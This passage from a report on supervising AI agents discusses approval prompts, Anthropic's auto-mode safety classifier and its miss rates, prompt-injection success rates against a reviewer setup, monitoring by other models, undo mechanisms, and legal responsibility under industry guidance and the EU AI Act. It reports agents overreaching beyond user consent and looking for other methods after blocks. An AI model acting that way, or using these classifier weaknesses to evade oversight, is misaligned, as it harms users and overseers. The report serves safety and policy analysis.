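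The 0.8 per cent average probably doesn't fit office work. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, whereas an agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions all day. Claude also classified the calls from the context of each call alone, so it couldn't always tell a real action from a simulated one. And some costly mistakes are reversible, such as the oversized database that ran up a bill for six months.

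Many companies already follow a version of this rule. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53 per cent let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and kept human review for riskier actions.

The agent can also decide when to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These stops direct a person's attention to difficult moments, but only those the agent recognises as difficult. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

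### Automatic screening

Another approach is to have software answer most of the prompts. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, and in late October the company began extending it to most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts actions in Claude Code:

- Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check, as do any that match a narrow rule the user has written.
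- Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control, which records successive versions of the code, lets people review them later.
- Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier built on a language model.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews the case again, reasoning step by step. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read, so neither a persuasive excuse from the agent nor an instruction hidden in a web page can influence it.

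| Test | Quick decision only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look greatly reduces needless interruptions but misses dangerous actions more often. The test had only 52 cases of overreach, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

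Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings.

If agents took 10 million actions a day and one in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be 1,000 dangerous actions a day. People who caught 13.6 per cent of them would let 864 through. Auto mode would let through about 110 at the miss rate from the tester study, or about 170 at the miss rate for real overreach. It would also wrongly block about 40,000 harmless actions. After most of these blocks, the agent would just look for a safer method, because the system turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

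Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, called Auto-review, in which a separate reviewer agent makes the final decision. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03 per cent of attempts with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated the feature.

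These checks are an improvement for people who were approving every prompt. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads each prompt carefully. The company still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

### Monitoring by other models, and undo

A screening classifier checks one action at a time, while a monitoring model can examine a whole task or its finished product. Auto mode includes this broader kind of review when one agent gives part of a job to another. The classifier first checks the assignment before the work starts, because the second agent receives its instructions as though they came from the user. It then reviews everything the second agent did before the results go back to the first, in case something the second agent read had hijacked it.

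Automated monitoring can cover far more work than people can. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers examined 84 per cent of pull requests. But researchers have only begun to measure how many faults such reviewers miss. People also have to read the alerts. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 100 tasks at a company that ran 50,000 a day, staff would have 500 false alarms to investigate each day.

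If people can reliably undo an agent's actions, they have less need to catch every mistake beforehand. For example, if every change to a purchase order creates a new version, a manager can review the day's changes in the evening and undo any that were wrong. Auto mode protects such records by blocking commands that overwrite a project's history. Its classifier also checks for unsaved work before allowing a command that could discard it.

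An employer can make more actions reversible by delaying them. For example, payments could wait in a queue until five o'clock, and emails to new addresses could wait ten minutes. The delay helps only if a person or a monitor checks the queue.

### Who answers for the harm

When supervision fails, several parties may have contributed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides the work of preventing harm among them in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026). Developers should anticipate how people will use their models and defend the models against prompt injection. Deployers, the organisations that offer agents to users, should isolate the agents, restrict their access, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant it.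 The brief also gives roles to tool suppliers and to outside services that agents deal with, such as shops.

This division of security tasks doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, which has an interest in sharing responsibility widely. But the Forum acknowledges that people may click through approval requests without reading them, creating an "illusion of oversight". An employee who approved a false payment at the four-hundredth prompt of the day could fairly object if the employer treated that click as proof of informed consent.

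Government guidance focuses more on limiting agents than on watching them. The NCSC's advice to consider doing without a language model is one example. Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, organisations should restrict what agents can access and define when a person must approve an action. Neither is binding. Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The tester study supports this, although Anthropic would also benefit from lighter rules.

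The EU's AI Act has binding rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Developers must design systems for these uses so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them automatically and stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent that checks invoices would normally fall outside these rules, but an employer who uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants could take on the developer's duties too. The Act provides for fines, but compensation for a supplier or customer harmed by an agent depends mainly on contracts and other laws.

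These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules won't stop an employer from asking one person to oversee 20 recruitment agents, even if that person has no time to read the prompts.
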